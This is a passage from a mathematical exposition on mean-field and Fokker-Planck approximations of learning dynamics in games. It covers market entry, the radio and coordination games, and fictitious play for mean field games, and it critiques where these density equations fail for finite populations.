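Kets (2007) reports in *The minority game*, a survey of learning in this kind of game, that most other experiments found aggregate learning without sorting. The number of entrants quickly approaches the equilibrium value while individuals keep switching between entering and staying out. One of these experiments, by Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport, lasted only 20 rounds, which is probably too short for sorting to appear.

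### An equation for propensities

Perepelitsa (2015), in *The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting*, replaces the list of players with a density *f*(*q*, *t*) of propensities. Let *p*(*q*) be the probability that a player with propensity *q* enters, and define

$$a=\int p\,f\,dq,\qquad b=\int p(1-p)\,f\,dq,\qquad \kappa=\frac cN$$

The average entry probability is *a*, so aggregate learning means that *a* approaches *κ*. The number *b* measures how much players still mix. It is at most 1/4, and it is zero when each player either always enters or always stays out, so sorting means that *b* tends to zero.

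For reinforcement learning, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Pick a player at random, with propensity *q*. The number of other entrants has mean *Na* − *p*(*q*) and a variance of about *Nb*.
2. The player enters with probability *p*(*q*), and *q* then changes by *h* times *c* − 1 minus the number of other entrants.
3. The average change is therefore *hp*(*q*)[*N*(*κ* − *a*) + *p*(*q*) − 1]. Perepelitsa drops *p*(*q*) − 1 because *N* is large.
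4. The average squared change is about *h*²*p*(*q*)[*N*²(*κ* − *a*)² + *Nb*].
5. A Taylor expansion, as in the derivation for random matches, turns these averages into a drift and a diffusion term.

With time measured in rounds, the result is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}+Nh(\kappa-a)\frac{\partial (pf)}{\partial q}=\frac{h^2}{2}\Big[N^2(\kappa-a)^2+Nb\Big]\frac{\partial^2(pf)}{\partial q^2}$$

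In fictitious play, *pf* becomes *f* on both sides because abstainers also update their propensities. All players update on a fixed schedule, so the squared average *N*²(*κ* − *a*)² shouldn't be in the diffusion term. This error has little effect once entry is close to capacity.

The drift is proportional to *Nh* and, near capacity, the diffusion is proportional to *Nh*². Perepelitsa therefore estimates that aggregate learning takes about 1/(*Nh*) rounds and sorting about 1/(*Nh*²). With *N* = 100 and *h* = 0.001, that is 10 and 10,000 rounds. These estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude. For example, if *p* is the logistic function 1/(1 + *e*^(−*q*)) and players start out undecided, the gap between *a* and *κ* takes about 40 rounds to shrink by a factor of *e* under fictitious play and 80 under reinforcement.

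Perepelitsa's fictitious players differ from those of Duffy and Hopkins in that their choices depend on the total in *q*, not on its average per round. A lasting payoff difference therefore eventually makes Perepelitsa's players almost certain of their choice, whereas Duffy and Hopkins's players keep making some random choices however long they play.

### What the 2026 paper proves

Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska returned to the reinforcement version in 2026, this time using the independence closure. Now let *κ* be (*c* − 1)/(*N* − 1), the entry probability in the symmetric equilibrium. In rounds, their equation is

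$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}+(N-1)h(\kappa-a)\frac{\partial (pf)}{\partial q}=\frac{h^2}{2}\Big[(N-1)^2(\kappa-a)^2+(N-1)\,a(1-a)\Big]\frac{\partial^2(pf)}{\partial q^2}$$

The main change is that *a*(1 − *a*) replaces *b*. Bou Dagher and colleagues prove three things about this equation.

There is exactly one solution if *p* is smooth and levels off gradually, and if the initial density is smooth and falls off exponentially in both directions.

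**Sorting.** The fraction of players with propensities in any bounded range tends to zero. The proof, which needs one more mild condition on the shape of *p*, studies the product

$$b\,\Big(\int p^2f^2\,dq\Big)^3$$

This product has a finite total over all time and can't rise quickly, so it must tend to zero. This can happen only if players stop mixing or the density becomes very thin, and either way few players are left in the middle.

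**Average entry.** The average entry probability ends up within a small distance of *κ*, and that distance is proportional to *h*. The argument is by contradiction. If entry stayed too low, the drift would push everyone's propensity upwards forever, and eventually too many people would enter. For this to work, the drift has to outweigh the diffusion, so the theorem has two further restrictions. Every player must always enter with at least some probability $p_{min}$, which is positive but smaller than *κ*, and *h* must satisfy

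$$\hat c\,h(N-1)<p_{min}^4$$

where *ĉ* is a constant that depends on *p* and on an auxiliary function in the proof.

This restriction is severe, because the conditions on the auxiliary function imply that *ĉ* is more than 12. With 100 players and $p_{min}=0.1$, *h* must be less than about one ten-millionth. With *h* = 0.001, no value of $p_{min}$ is large enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so average entry may well approach capacity in these cases too. Because $p_{min}$ is positive, even the players least inclined to enter sometimes do, so sorting isn't complete in the everyday sense.

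### Noise that everyone shares

The 2015 and 2026 equations differ in how random they make the head count once players have sorted into those who always enter and those who never do. Suppose there are 50 of each, so exactly 50 players enter every round. In the 2015 equation *b* is zero, so the noise disappears, as it should. In the 2026 equation *a*(1 − *a*) is 1/4, which implies a head count with a standard deviation of 5.

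The independence closure causes this error. A real population has the same people in every round, but the closure treats the other players as fresh random draws from the density. The number of habitual entrants among them therefore varies from round to round, and the noise in the 2026 equation never stops. If average entry is at *κ*, a player's propensity follows a random walk without drift, which keeps returning to the middle. At any late time few players are undecided, but individuals still switch between habitually entering and habitually staying out. In Duffy and Hopkins's theorem, each player settles on one or the other.

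Both equations have a more basic problem with how they treat noise. Under fictitious play, if only 45 players enter when 50 could have, everyone learns that entering was a good idea. All propensities rise by about 5*h*, so the differences between players hardly change. Any observation that everyone shares likewise shifts the density without widening it. Yet Perepelitsa's equation for fictitious play treats this shared noise as diffusion, which is the only thing that makes its players sort.

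The part of the noise that is separate for each player comes from that player's own choices. Under the fictitious-play rule, the gap between the propensities of players *i* and *j* changes in one round by *h* if only *i* enters, by −*h* if only *j* enters, and otherwise not at all. For two undecided players, chance alone would produce a typical gap of 1 after about 2 million rounds. The 2015 equation gives 20,000 rounds, which is too few by a factor of *N*.

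Under reinforcement learning the noise does separate players, because only those who enter learn anything from the head count. If players enter half the time, about half the variance is shared and half is separate. So 10,000 rounds is a reasonable estimate for sorting by luck in that model. But luck isn't the main reason players sort in either model.

### The missing push

The gap between two fictitious players grows on average by

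$$h(p_i-p_j)$$

per round. Between a habitual entrant and a habitual abstainer, it grows by 1 every 1,000 rounds when *h* = 0.001. This is the instability that Duffy and Hopkins found at the mixed equilibria, where a player who enters more often than the others has more reason to enter.

Both equations leave this effect out. Perepelitsa omits it by dropping *p*(*q*) − 1 from the average change. That term is small compared with *N*(*κ* − *a*) at first, but *N*(*κ* − *a*) almost vanishes once entry reaches capacity, and *p*(*q*) is then the only part of the drift that differs between players. Bou Dagher and colleagues omit it by using the independence closure, under which every player expects to face (*N* − 1)*a* other entrants.

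With 50 habitual entrants among 100 players and a capacity of 50, each entrant faces 49 other entrants and each abstainer faces 50. Entering earns an entrant zero and would lose an abstainer *h*, so nobody wants to switch. Under the closure, everyone faces 49.5 other entrants, so entrants and abstainers have the same incentive to enter. This error of half a person would be negligible if payoffs depended on shares, but it changes who should enter when they depend on a head count.

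The omission is inconsistent with Perepelitsa's assumptions. The dropped push is of order *h* per round, and the remaining diffusion is of order *Nh*². Since the derivation assumes that *Nh* is small, the dropped term is larger than the one it keeps.

The table compares the different versions of fictitious play by the time *b* takes to fall from 0.25 to 0.025. The calculation assumes 100 players who all start undecided, a capacity of 50, *h* = 0.001 and logistic choice.

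| Description | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Perepelitsa's exponential estimate | 46,000 |
| Perepelitsa's equation, solved | 68 million |
| The same equation with the 2026 noise term | 10 million |
| Players who follow the fictitious-play rule | about 28,000 |

Perepelitsa obtains the exponential estimate by postulating that *b* shrinks at a rate proportional to the diffusion. But in the equation itself, the diffusion weakens as players sort and *b* falls, so *b* shrinks only like one over the cube root of time. With the 2026 noise term, the diffusion doesn't weaken, and *b* shrinks like one over the square root of time.

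For the players, chance creates small differences, which then grow exponentially because the push is missing. The exponential estimate is close to the 28,000 rounds the players need only by coincidence. If *h* is ten times smaller, the estimate rises a hundredfold to 4.6 million rounds, while the players need only about 320,000.

A better equation for fictitious play would put *p*(*q*) − 1 back into the drift, limit the diffusion to the randomness specific to each player, and add a random shift that moves the whole density at once. It would still describe one density, but its solution would differ from run to run because the shift is random.

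### Players who ignore their own effect

Perepelitsa's appendix contains another version of the fictitious-play rule, apparently by mistake. It omits the correction for a player's own entry, so an abstainer adds *h*(*c* − *m*) instead of *h*(*c* − *m* − 1). Everyone then adds the same amount in every round, so the gaps between players never change. A population that starts undecided therefore never sorts, although the equation derived from this rule predicts that it will.

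Physicists have studied this kind of learner in the minority game, where an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In the standard model, each player has a few rules for turning recent outcomes into a choice, and scores each rule by how well it would have done. Players don't consider that using a different rule might have changed which side won. Kets points out that this biases the scores against the rule currently in use, even in an infinitely large population.

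In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina added a reward to the rule each player is using, to compensate for the player's own effect on the total. The players reach Nash equilibria with the full reward but not without it, and in a crowded game without the reward, the number on each side fluctuates widely. Each player's effect on the total is only of relative order 1/*N*, but when there are many players, even a tiny reward reduces the fluctuations by a finite amount.

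Shared noise matters in the minority game too. In *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, Marsili and Challet derived equations in which the random terms of different players are correlated. Each correlation vanishes as the population grows, but they keep all the correlations because together these restrict how the players' scores can move. *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games* makes the related point that, in a large population, a single player's score obeys a Fokker-Planck equation, but the scores of all players together need not, since many small deviations can add up.

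Ignoring one's own effect could also explain why most entry experiments find no sorting. Kets favours the minority-game model partly because it predicts average play near equilibrium with persistent fluctuations, but slow sorting would look much the same in a short experiment. Longer experiments could separate the two explanations, since only people who allow for their own entry should eventually sort. Duffy and Hopkins's groups did move towards sorting within 100 rounds, but in a group of six, players can easily notice that their own entry has lowered the payoff.

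## Checking the approximation against a finite population

Perepelitsa checked the density of records against one simulated run of 1,000 players. A single run can't show how the error depends on the number of players or on how long they play. A model simple enough to solve exactly helps with this, so this section starts with players who keep no records and respond only to what the others are doing now.

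### The head count as a random walk

*N* operators play the radio game. Each has a current channel and reconsiders it at random times, on average once per unit of time, so almost surely only one operator revises at any moment. The reviser looks at the other *N* − 1 players and chooses by the logit rule. If a fraction *x* of them are on L, the reviser picks L with probability

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1-2x)}}$$

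Let *n* be the number of players on L. It goes up by one when an R player switches and down by one when an L player does. These events happen at the rates

$$\lambda_n=(N-n)\,\sigma\Big(\tfrac{n}{N-1}\Big),\qquad \mu_n=n\Big[1-\sigma\Big(\tfrac{n-1}{N-1}\Big)\Big]$$

The probability $P_n(t)$ of each head count then obeys the master equation

$$\frac{dP_n}{dt}=\lambda_{n-1}P_{n-1}-(\lambda_n+\mu_n)P_n+\mu_{n+1}P_{n+1}$$

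The first and last terms are arrivals from neighbouring head counts, and the middle term is departures. With 100 players there are 101 such equations, which a computer solves at once. The long-run distribution even has a formula, because an R player deciding at *n* and an L player deciding at *n* + 1 see the same *n* others on L:

$$P_n\;\propto\;\binom Nn\,e^{\beta n(N-n)/(N-1)}$$

To get a Fokker-Planck equation, treat the share *x* = *n*/*N* as continuous and expand the neighbouring terms in steps of 1/*N*. The first-order terms give the drift and the second-order terms give the diffusion:

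$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big[(\sigma-x)\,p\Big]+\frac{1}{2N}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\Big[(\sigma+x-2x\sigma)\,p\Big]$$

This equation resembles Perepelitsa's, but here *p*(*x*, *t*) is the probability that the whole population has share *x*, whereas in Perepelitsa's it is the fraction of players who hold a given record.

Near the even split the drift is −(1 + *β*/2)(*x* − ½), and the bracket in the diffusion term is ½. The variance *v* of the share therefore changes at the rate −2(1 + *β*/2)*v* + 1/(2*N*), and it settles where this is zero:

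$$v=\frac{1}{4N(1+\beta/2)}$$

If *β* = 0, this is the variance of the fraction of heads in *N* fair coin tosses. If *β* = 2, it is half that, because revisers tend to leave the more crowded channel, and the standard deviation is 0.035 for 100 players and 0.0035 for 10,000.

In the example with fading records, individual beliefs also had a typical deviation of 0.035, but the match is a coincidence. The noise in individual beliefs has variance of order *h*, and adding players does not reduce it because each player still sees one opponent at a time. The noise in the share has variance of order 1/*N* because random differences between players mostly cancel out. A model with private records has both kinds of noise, but how far the population as a whole strays depends on *N*.

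### How long the population follows the average path

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, proved a bound on the distance between a finite population and its mean-field path. They assume that one player revises at a time, at intervals of 1/*N*, and that the chance of each switch depends continuously on the current shares and not on the date or on *N*. The drift must also be Lipschitz, which means that the drifts at two states differ by at most a constant *K* times the distance between the states. For a large enough *N*, the chance that any share strays by *ε* or more before time *T* is then at most

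$$2m\,e^{-\varepsilon^2cN},\qquad c=\frac{e^{-2KT}}{8TC}$$

where *m* is the number of independent shares and *C* depends on the size of the drift.

For a fixed *T*, the risk falls exponentially as the population grows. But to keep the same guarantee over a longer time, *N* has to grow like *T*·*e*^(2*KT*). In the radio game with *β* = 2, *K* is 2 and *C* is about 7. For the bound to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the share stays within 0.1 of its path, *N* must be about 1.1 million for *T* = 1, 120 million for *T* = 2 and 5 × 10^13 for *T* = 5.

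These numbers are very conservative. With 1,000 players, the long-run standard deviation is 0.011, so a deviation of 0.1 is nine standard deviations. The proof has to cover every game, so it uses the worst case, in which early errors grow as fast as the drift could drive two paths apart. In the radio game, the drift pulls paths together instead. The bound shows that the approximation becomes exact as *N* grows, but it is almost no help in choosing *N*.

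It also doesn't apply directly to fictitious play with perfect memory, because, as Benaïm and Weibull point out, the steps there shrink over time.

Exact best responses fall outside the theorem too, because the drift jumps at a tie. The jump causes no trouble in the radio game. If 100 exact best responders revise one at a time, the number on L goes to 50 and stays there, since each R player then sees 50 of the 99 others on L and each L player sees only 49. In the coordination game, where operators earn 1 for being on the *same* channel, the jump matters most when the population starts evenly split. The first player to revise switches, everyone else then prefers that player's new channel, and the population ends up there. Since the best-response dynamics has many solutions from the even split, a theorem could show at most that a large population stays close to one of them, but not which one.

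*Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (Grassi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Pisa, studies a model that is closer to fictitious play because each player has a state, such as a balance of tokens for using a shared resource. Players occasionally revise the policy that maps their states to actions. If the revision rule is Lipschitz, the joint distribution of states and policies converges in probability to its mean-field path over any finite time as the number of players *N* grows. Grassi also proves that a stationary equilibrium of the mean-field game is an approximate equilibrium for a large enough finite population. In simulations, the error shrank like 1/√*N*.

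A state in that model changes only with the player's own action, so it can't record what opponents did. But the thesis relies on a theorem by Thomas Kurtz that is more general. If fictitious players remember their last five observations and use the logit rule, there are 32 possible memories. One match changes the fraction of players with any given memory by at most 2/*N*, at a rate that depends smoothly on the current fractions. Kurtz's theorem then applies, and its limit is exactly the equation given by the independence closure. So for short memories and smooth responses, the closure is provably correct over any fixed time. It remains unproved for Perepelitsa's players, who have continuous records and responses that jump.

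### Corrections for small populations

A single run typically misses the mean-field path by an amount of order 1/√*N*, but runs that are too high partly cancel runs that are too low. The average over many runs is off by only about 1/*N*, and Gast and Van Houdt (2017), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation*, showed how to calculate that remaining error. They assume that the drift is twice differentiable and that every path approaches the same resting point exponentially fast. The long-run average of the share is then

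$$x^*+\frac VN+\text{smaller terms}$$

With two actions, write *f* for the drift and *Q* for the bracket in the diffusion term, both at the resting point *x*\*. If *f* does not itself depend on *N*, then

$$W=\frac{Q}{2|f'|},\qquad V=\frac{f''\,W}{2|f'|}$$

*W*/*N* is the variance. *V* comes from the curvature of the response, since the average of a curved function is not the function of the average. (The fact that players exclude themselves when they look at the others does change the rates here, but its effects on L players and R players cancel at this order.)

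In the symmetric radio game *V* is zero, so take the version in which playing L against R earns 2. With *β* = 10 the mean-field share is 0.6465, and the formula gives *V* = −0.112. For ten players, a rather extreme test, the results are:

| | Average share on L |
|---|---|
| Mean field | 0.6465 |
| With the 1/*N* correction | 0.6354 |
| Exact | 0.6335 |

The correction removes about 85 percent of the error. Gast and Van Houdt report similar gains for queues. In a system of ten servers at 90 percent load, where each job joins the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, the average queue length was 2.80 in simulations, compared with 2.35 from the mean-field approximation and 2.75 with the correction.

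With more actions, *W* solves a matrix equation that standard software handles quickly. Gast and Van Houdt needed less than a second for 500 dimensions. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) extends the method to populations whose members all differ. The mean-field error is again of order 1/*N*, and the correction reduces it to order 1/*N*².

This approach does not work in the long run for a game with two stable equilibria or a persistent cycle, because there is no single resting point to correct.

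### Waiting for a switch

In the coordination game, *σ*(*x*) becomes 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(2*x*−1))). The even split is unstable if *β* is above 2. With *β* = 3, the stable shares playing L are 7 percent and 93 percent, and the mean-field population moves to the one on its side of the even split and stays there forever.

A finite population that starts near the even split can depart from the mean-field prediction early on, because the instability there amplifies random fluctuations. For *β* = 3, the effect is roughly that of adding a random error with standard deviation √(0.5/*N*) to the starting share on L. This is 0.07 for 100 players, so if 57 of them start on L, the population first settles on R about 16 percent of the time. With 10,000 players, the risk is the same when 50.7 percent start on L.

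Even a population that has settled will eventually switch. The long-run probability of a share *x* is roughly proportional to *e*^(*NW*(*x*)), where

$$W(x)=-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x)-\beta x(1-x)$$

This *W* is a function of the share and is unrelated to the variance constant above. For *β* = 3, *W* is 0.058 at the two stable shares and −0.057 at the even split. The difference, 0.115 per player, is the barrier. To cross it, the population has to pass through head counts that are *e*^(0.115*N*) times less likely than its usual ones. This factor is about 300 for 50 players and 100,000 for 100.

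The waiting time also has a prefactor of about 20 here, which hardly depends on *N*. Times in the table are in units of the average interval between one player's revisions.

| Players | Average time to switch from one channel to the other |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6,600 |
| 100 | 2 million |
| 200 | 2 × 10^11 |

The mean-field approximation predicts that a convention lasts forever. With 50 players who revise daily, it lasts about 18 years on average, and with 200 players it lasts so long that the error doesn't matter in practice. Benaïm and Weibull prove more generally that the time a population spends near an attractor grows at least exponentially with *N*.

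The barriers also determine where the population spends most of its time in the very long run. It will be near one attractor if the barrier to leaving that attractor is higher than the barrier to reaching it. Consider the earlier stag hunt, but with one population and *β* = 10. The barrier is 1.04 per player for leaving hare and 6.04 for leaving stag, so the population eventually spends nearly all its time hunting stag. But if 20 players start out hunting hare, the first switch takes on the order of *e*^(1.04 × 20), or a billion units of time. Over much shorter periods, the long-run prediction is irrelevant, though correct, and the mean-field prediction is more useful because it depends on where the players started.

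Imitation produces a worse failure, because an action that dies out never returns if players only copy actions currently in use. Benaïm and Weibull note that under mild conditions any finite population of imitators ends up using a single action. In the mean-field description of the radio game, an even split between channels is stable when imitators are more likely to abandon the worse channel. But any finite population of these imitators eventually ends up on one channel and stays there, so its members keep colliding.

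### Why the Fokker-Planck equation gets the exponent wrong

The Fokker-Planck equation for the share includes the noise, so it can be used to calculate switching times. The calculated times are exponential in *N*, as they should be, but the exponent is wrong.

Suppose that at some share, moves back towards the stable point happen at rate *μ* and moves away from it at rate *λ*. For each player by which the population gets further away, the master equation makes the state rarer by a factor of *μ*/*λ*, which adds ln(*μ*/*λ*) to the exponent. The Fokker-Planck equation adds

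$$\frac{2(\mu-\lambda)}{\mu+\lambda}$$

instead. If the two rates are nearly equal, the two expressions nearly agree. If *μ* is three times *λ*, they are 1.10 and 1.00. If it is a hundred times *λ*, they are 4.61 and 1.96. The second expression never exceeds 2, however strong the opposition, so the Fokker-Planck equation always makes the barrier too low and the switch too early.

The error comes from the Taylor expansion, which keeps only the mean and variance of the steps. These are enough to describe ordinary fluctuations, in which many small steps add up to something close to a bell curve. But a switch requires a long run of unlikely steps against the drift, and its probability depends on the full distribution of the steps.

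The error in the predicted time depends on *β*. With *β* = 3, the Fokker-Planck barrier is 0.114 instead of 0.115, so the predicted time is about 10 percent too short for 100 players and too short by a factor of about three for 1,000. With *β* = 10, the Fokker-Planck barrier is 0.82 instead of 1.81, and the predicted time is too short by a factor of several hundred million for 20 players.

Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, found the same problem in models of epidemics and animal populations. For an epidemic in a population of 1,000, the Fokker-Planck equation gave a time until the disease dies out that was about 10^7 times too short. They also considered choosing a new drift and diffusion that give the correct barrier, but the resulting equation can't match both the extinction time and the distribution of the population before extinction. They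 therefore recommend calculating the waiting time with the exact sum or its large-*N* formula. The variance formula from the Fokker-Planck equation still works for small fluctuations around a stable point.

### Learning in large anonymous games

The results so far are about how well an equation approximates a given population. In *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2011) asked the more practical question of whether a large population can learn an equilibrium quickly enough to be useful in, say, a computer network with thousands of users.

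The players in Kash and colleagues' model are stage learners. They stick to one action for a whole stage, apart from trying others in a small fraction *ε* of rounds, and then switch to the action with the highest average payoff in that stage. They need to know only their own actions and payoffs. Kash and colleagues prove that if *ε* is small enough and the stages are long enough, all but a small fraction of players find an approximate best response in every stage. The population therefore follows best-reply dynamics, in which everyone switches at once. If those dynamics converge from the starting point no matter which approximate best responses players choose, the population also converges, after a number of stages that doesn't depend on the number of players.

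The proof assumes infinitely many players. With finitely many, there is always a tiny chance that everyone makes a mistake at the same time, so the guarantee covers most rounds, not all. The condition on best-reply dynamics also excludes some games, such as the radio game, where players who all switch at once never settle. Kash and colleagues suggest that using the whole history of stages, in the spirit of fictitious play, might extend the result to such games.

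In the main simulation, players chose an effort from 0 to 19 and were matched at random. In a population of two, the players behaved chaotically. In a population of ten, they learned but made frequent mistakes, and in a population of a hundred, they all got close to the equilibrium effort of 8. Populations of up to 5,000 did about as well. Larger populations learn more reliably because one player's experiment has less effect on what the others see.

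Convergence took about 10,000 rounds with random matching. When payoffs depended on everyone's average effort instead, stages could be ten times shorter, and the number of stages stayed about the same. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009) found a similar tenfold difference with other payoffs in the conference version of *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*. Random matching is slower because each agent sees only one opponent at a time. Publishing statistics about what people are doing reduces this delay, but increasing *N* doesn't.

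In a simulated market for services, replacing ten percent of the players in every stage made essentially no difference to the learners. Kash and colleagues also prove that a small enough fraction of players can behave in any way, even maliciously, without stopping the others from learning.

Three counterexamples show which assumptions matter:

- Three players climb a "ladder" of actions together, and one mistake can send them back to the bottom. With 40 actions, best-reply dynamics need at most 42 stages, but the learners took 247 on average.
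- The same ladder causes the same trouble in a large population if everybody's payoff depends on three particular people. The game is then no longer anonymous, and the size of the crowd is irrelevant.
- One action always pays 1, and the other pays 10 if all the other players do the same thing and 0 otherwise. Ten learners found the good equilibrium. A thousand got stuck on the safe action, because somebody was always experimenting.

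In the last game, the approximation is less accurate for a larger population. The payoffs in that game are discontinuous, so one player's influence doesn't shrink as the population grows.

### What to check before trusting the density

Most of the failures above show up in a short calculation or a cheap simulation.

1. *Small groups.* Calculate the typical fluctuation of each group's share, and *V*/*N* if the response is smooth. If either is as large as the effect of interest, simulate that group player by player. What counts is the size of the group that players face, not the size of the whole population.
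2. *Repeated partners.* Work out what fraction of a player's observations comes from the same opponent. It is 1/(*N* − 1) with random matching and 1 in fixed pairs. Someone who only ever meets five neighbours is in a small group, even in a city of a million.
3. *Shared shocks.* Simulate the population at two sizes, one four times the other. If players' luck is separate, the typical deviation of the share halves. If it hardly changes, something is hitting everyone at once, as in the market entry games, and no number of players will average it away.
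4. *Near-ties.* With exact best responses, count the players whose next observation could change their action. If that is a large part of the population, a small error in the predicted share can become a large error in behaviour.
5. *Several equilibria.* Find the unstable point between them and compare its distance from the starting point with the noise, which is of order 1/√*N*. If the two are similar, report the probability of reaching each equilibrium instead of a single path.
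6. *Horizons too long for* N. Calculate the barrier from the logarithm of the rates, not from the Fokker-Planck equation. The population needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. In the coordination game with *β* = 3, about 134 players are enough to keep the chance of a switch within a million units of time down to one percent.

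## Using fictitious play to compute equilibria of mean field games

In a mean field game, each player steers a state over time, such as a position on a road, rather than picking from a short list of actions as in the games so far. Each player tries to minimize an objective that depends on where everybody else is. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced these games in the 2000s, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines did so independently. The equilibria of these games are usually too complicated to write down, and fictitious play is one way to compute them.

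### Planning backwards, moving forwards

Players move on a long line from time 0 to time *T*. Each can choose any speed *v*, at a cost of *v*²/2 per unit of time, and independent random shocks push each player around. A player at *x* also incurs a running cost *f* and a final cost *g*, both of which may depend on the density *m* of players.

Suppose a player knows how the crowd will move. Let *u*(*x*, *t*) be the lowest cost the player can expect from time *t* onwards, starting at *x*. At time *T* this is just the final cost, so one works backwards from there:

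$$-\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}-\nu\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}+\frac12\Big(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\Big)^2=f(x,m(t)),\qquad u(x,T)=g(x,m(T))$$

This is a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and *ν* measures the strength of the shocks. The best velocity is −∂*u*/∂*x*, towards places with a lower remaining cost. If everyone moves this way, the crowd follows a Fokker-Planck equation forwards from its known starting density:

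$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big(m\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\Big)+\nu\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x^2}$$

In an equilibrium, *u* and *m* solve both equations. We can't solve them one after the other, because the backward equation depends on the crowd's whole future path and the forward equation depends on everyone's plan.

A small game, made up for this section, has an easy solution. Players start around zero, with an average position of zero, and the game lasts one unit of time. There is no running cost. At the end, a player at *x* pays 2*Mx*, where *M* is the crowd's average final position, so it pays to end up on the opposite side from the crowd. A player who expects *M* has

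$$u(x,t)=2Mx-2M^2(1-t)$$

and moves at velocity −2*M* throughout. If everyone expects *M*, the average final position is therefore −2*M*. The two agree only when *M* is zero, so in equilibrium nobody moves except through shocks.

### Two clocks

The time variable in Perepelitsa's equation is the time over which players learn, whereas in a mean field game's Fokker-Planck equation it is time within the game, and a complete solution describes a single play.

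*Learning in Mean Field Games* (Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo, 2015) gives the example of people who drive to work every day. Game time runs from the start of the rush hour to its end, with the Fokker-Planck equation describing how cars move along the roads, while learning time is counted in days. Each evening, drivers revise their forecast of the traffic. They drive differently the next morning, so the Fokker-Planck equation has a new solution for the whole rush hour.

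In the algorithm, all players observe the same past and forecast the same traffic. They differ only in position, so the algorithm also has no density of beliefs. Given the forecast, the Fokker-Planck equation is linear, unlike the one for records, because a driver's velocity depends on the expected traffic rather than the actual traffic.

### The algorithm

Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo's procedure repeats these steps:

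1. Guess the crowd's path $\bar m(t)$, meaning its density at every time from 0 to *T*.
2. Solve the backward equation against this path to get the best response.
3. Solve the forward equation to get the path *m* that results if everyone plays this best response.
4. Average the new path into the old ones, giving every round equal weight.
5. Go back to step 2 with the average as the new guess.

Each round needs only one backward and one forward calculation, both of which are routine in low dimensions.

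The averaging is essential in the small game. In the table, the starting guess is that the crowd will end up at 1 on average, and it counts as the first round. The last column gives the exploitability without shocks when players carry out the plans from all rounds so far in equal proportions.

| Round | Guess without averaging | Guess with averaging | Best response to the averaged guess | Exploitability |
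|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | −512 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Without averaging, players overreact to the last round by a factor of two and the guesses explode. With averaging, the guess reaches the equilibrium in round three. (If the starting guess gets no weight, as in Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo's version, the guesses are 1, −2, 1, 0.)

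Exploitability is still 1 in round three, because two thirds of the players are moving right at speed 1 and one third left at speed 2. These movements cancel in the average, but each player is still penalized for moving. From then on, exploitability is 3/*n* after *n* rounds, as the penalized early plans make up less and less of the mixture.

More generally, if the best response to *m* is −*bm*, repeatedly replacing the guess with its best response converges only when *b* is below 1. The best response is then a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Tembine, Tempone and Vilanova (2012), in *Mean-field learning*, note that most learning algorithms for large games with continuous actions are limited to this case. Averaging works for every positive *b*, and the guess eventually shrinks like *n*^(−(1+*b*)).

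Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) show in *Convergence Analysis and Acceleration of Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games* that the small game is typical. When costs are monotone, so that crowding makes a place less attractive, a crowd path and the best response to it lie, in a sense they make precise, on opposite sides of the equilibrium. An average of the two can therefore be closer to the equilibrium than either.

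Averaging does not help if players want to join the crowd. If 2*Mx* is added to their payoff at the end instead of subtracted, the best response to *m* is 2*m*, and the averaged guesses grow without bound as 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and so on.

### Why it converges in potential games

Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo prove convergence for potential games. Here this means that there is a function *F* of the density such that moving a few players from one place to another changes *F* in proportion to the difference in *f* between the two places, and likewise a function *G* for the final cost *g*. Write *w* for the flux, the density times the velocity. With the movement cost used above, the potential of the whole game is

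$$\Phi(m,w)=\int_0^T\!\!\int\frac{w^2}{2m}\,dx\,dt+\int_0^T F(m(t))\,dt+G(m(T))$$

This isn't the crowd's total cost. In the small game the players together pay 2*M*² in final costs, while *G* is only *M*².

The proof follows the one by Monderer and Shapley for ordinary potential games:

1. Let $a_n$ be the mean squared difference between the average velocity and the best-response velocity. Round *n* lowers Φ by at least a constant times $a_n/n$, apart from overshoots that again add up to a finite amount. Φ can't fall forever, so the sum of all the $a_n/n$ is finite.
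2. That would still allow $a_n$ to be large now and then. But the best response changes by at most a constant times 1/*n* from one round to the next, so an $a_n$ that is large in one round stays large for a fixed percentage of additional rounds. Each such stretch adds at least a fixed amount to the sum, so there can be only finitely many of them, and $a_n$ tends to zero.
3. In the limit, the crowd moves exactly as the best response prescribes, which is an equilibrium.

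If costs are also monotone, the equilibrium is unique and the paths converge to it. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that every limit point is an equilibrium. It doesn't rule out a sequence that keeps moving among several equilibria forever, like the frequencies in Moon's example. The theorem also gives no convergence rate.

These steps use individual shocks to keep the density smooth. Without shocks, players can pile up at a point, and the velocities in step 1 may no longer be well defined. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo therefore average distributions over whole trajectories. They prove the same kind of result, first for an infinite population and then for a large finite one.

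### Exploitability under monotone payoffs

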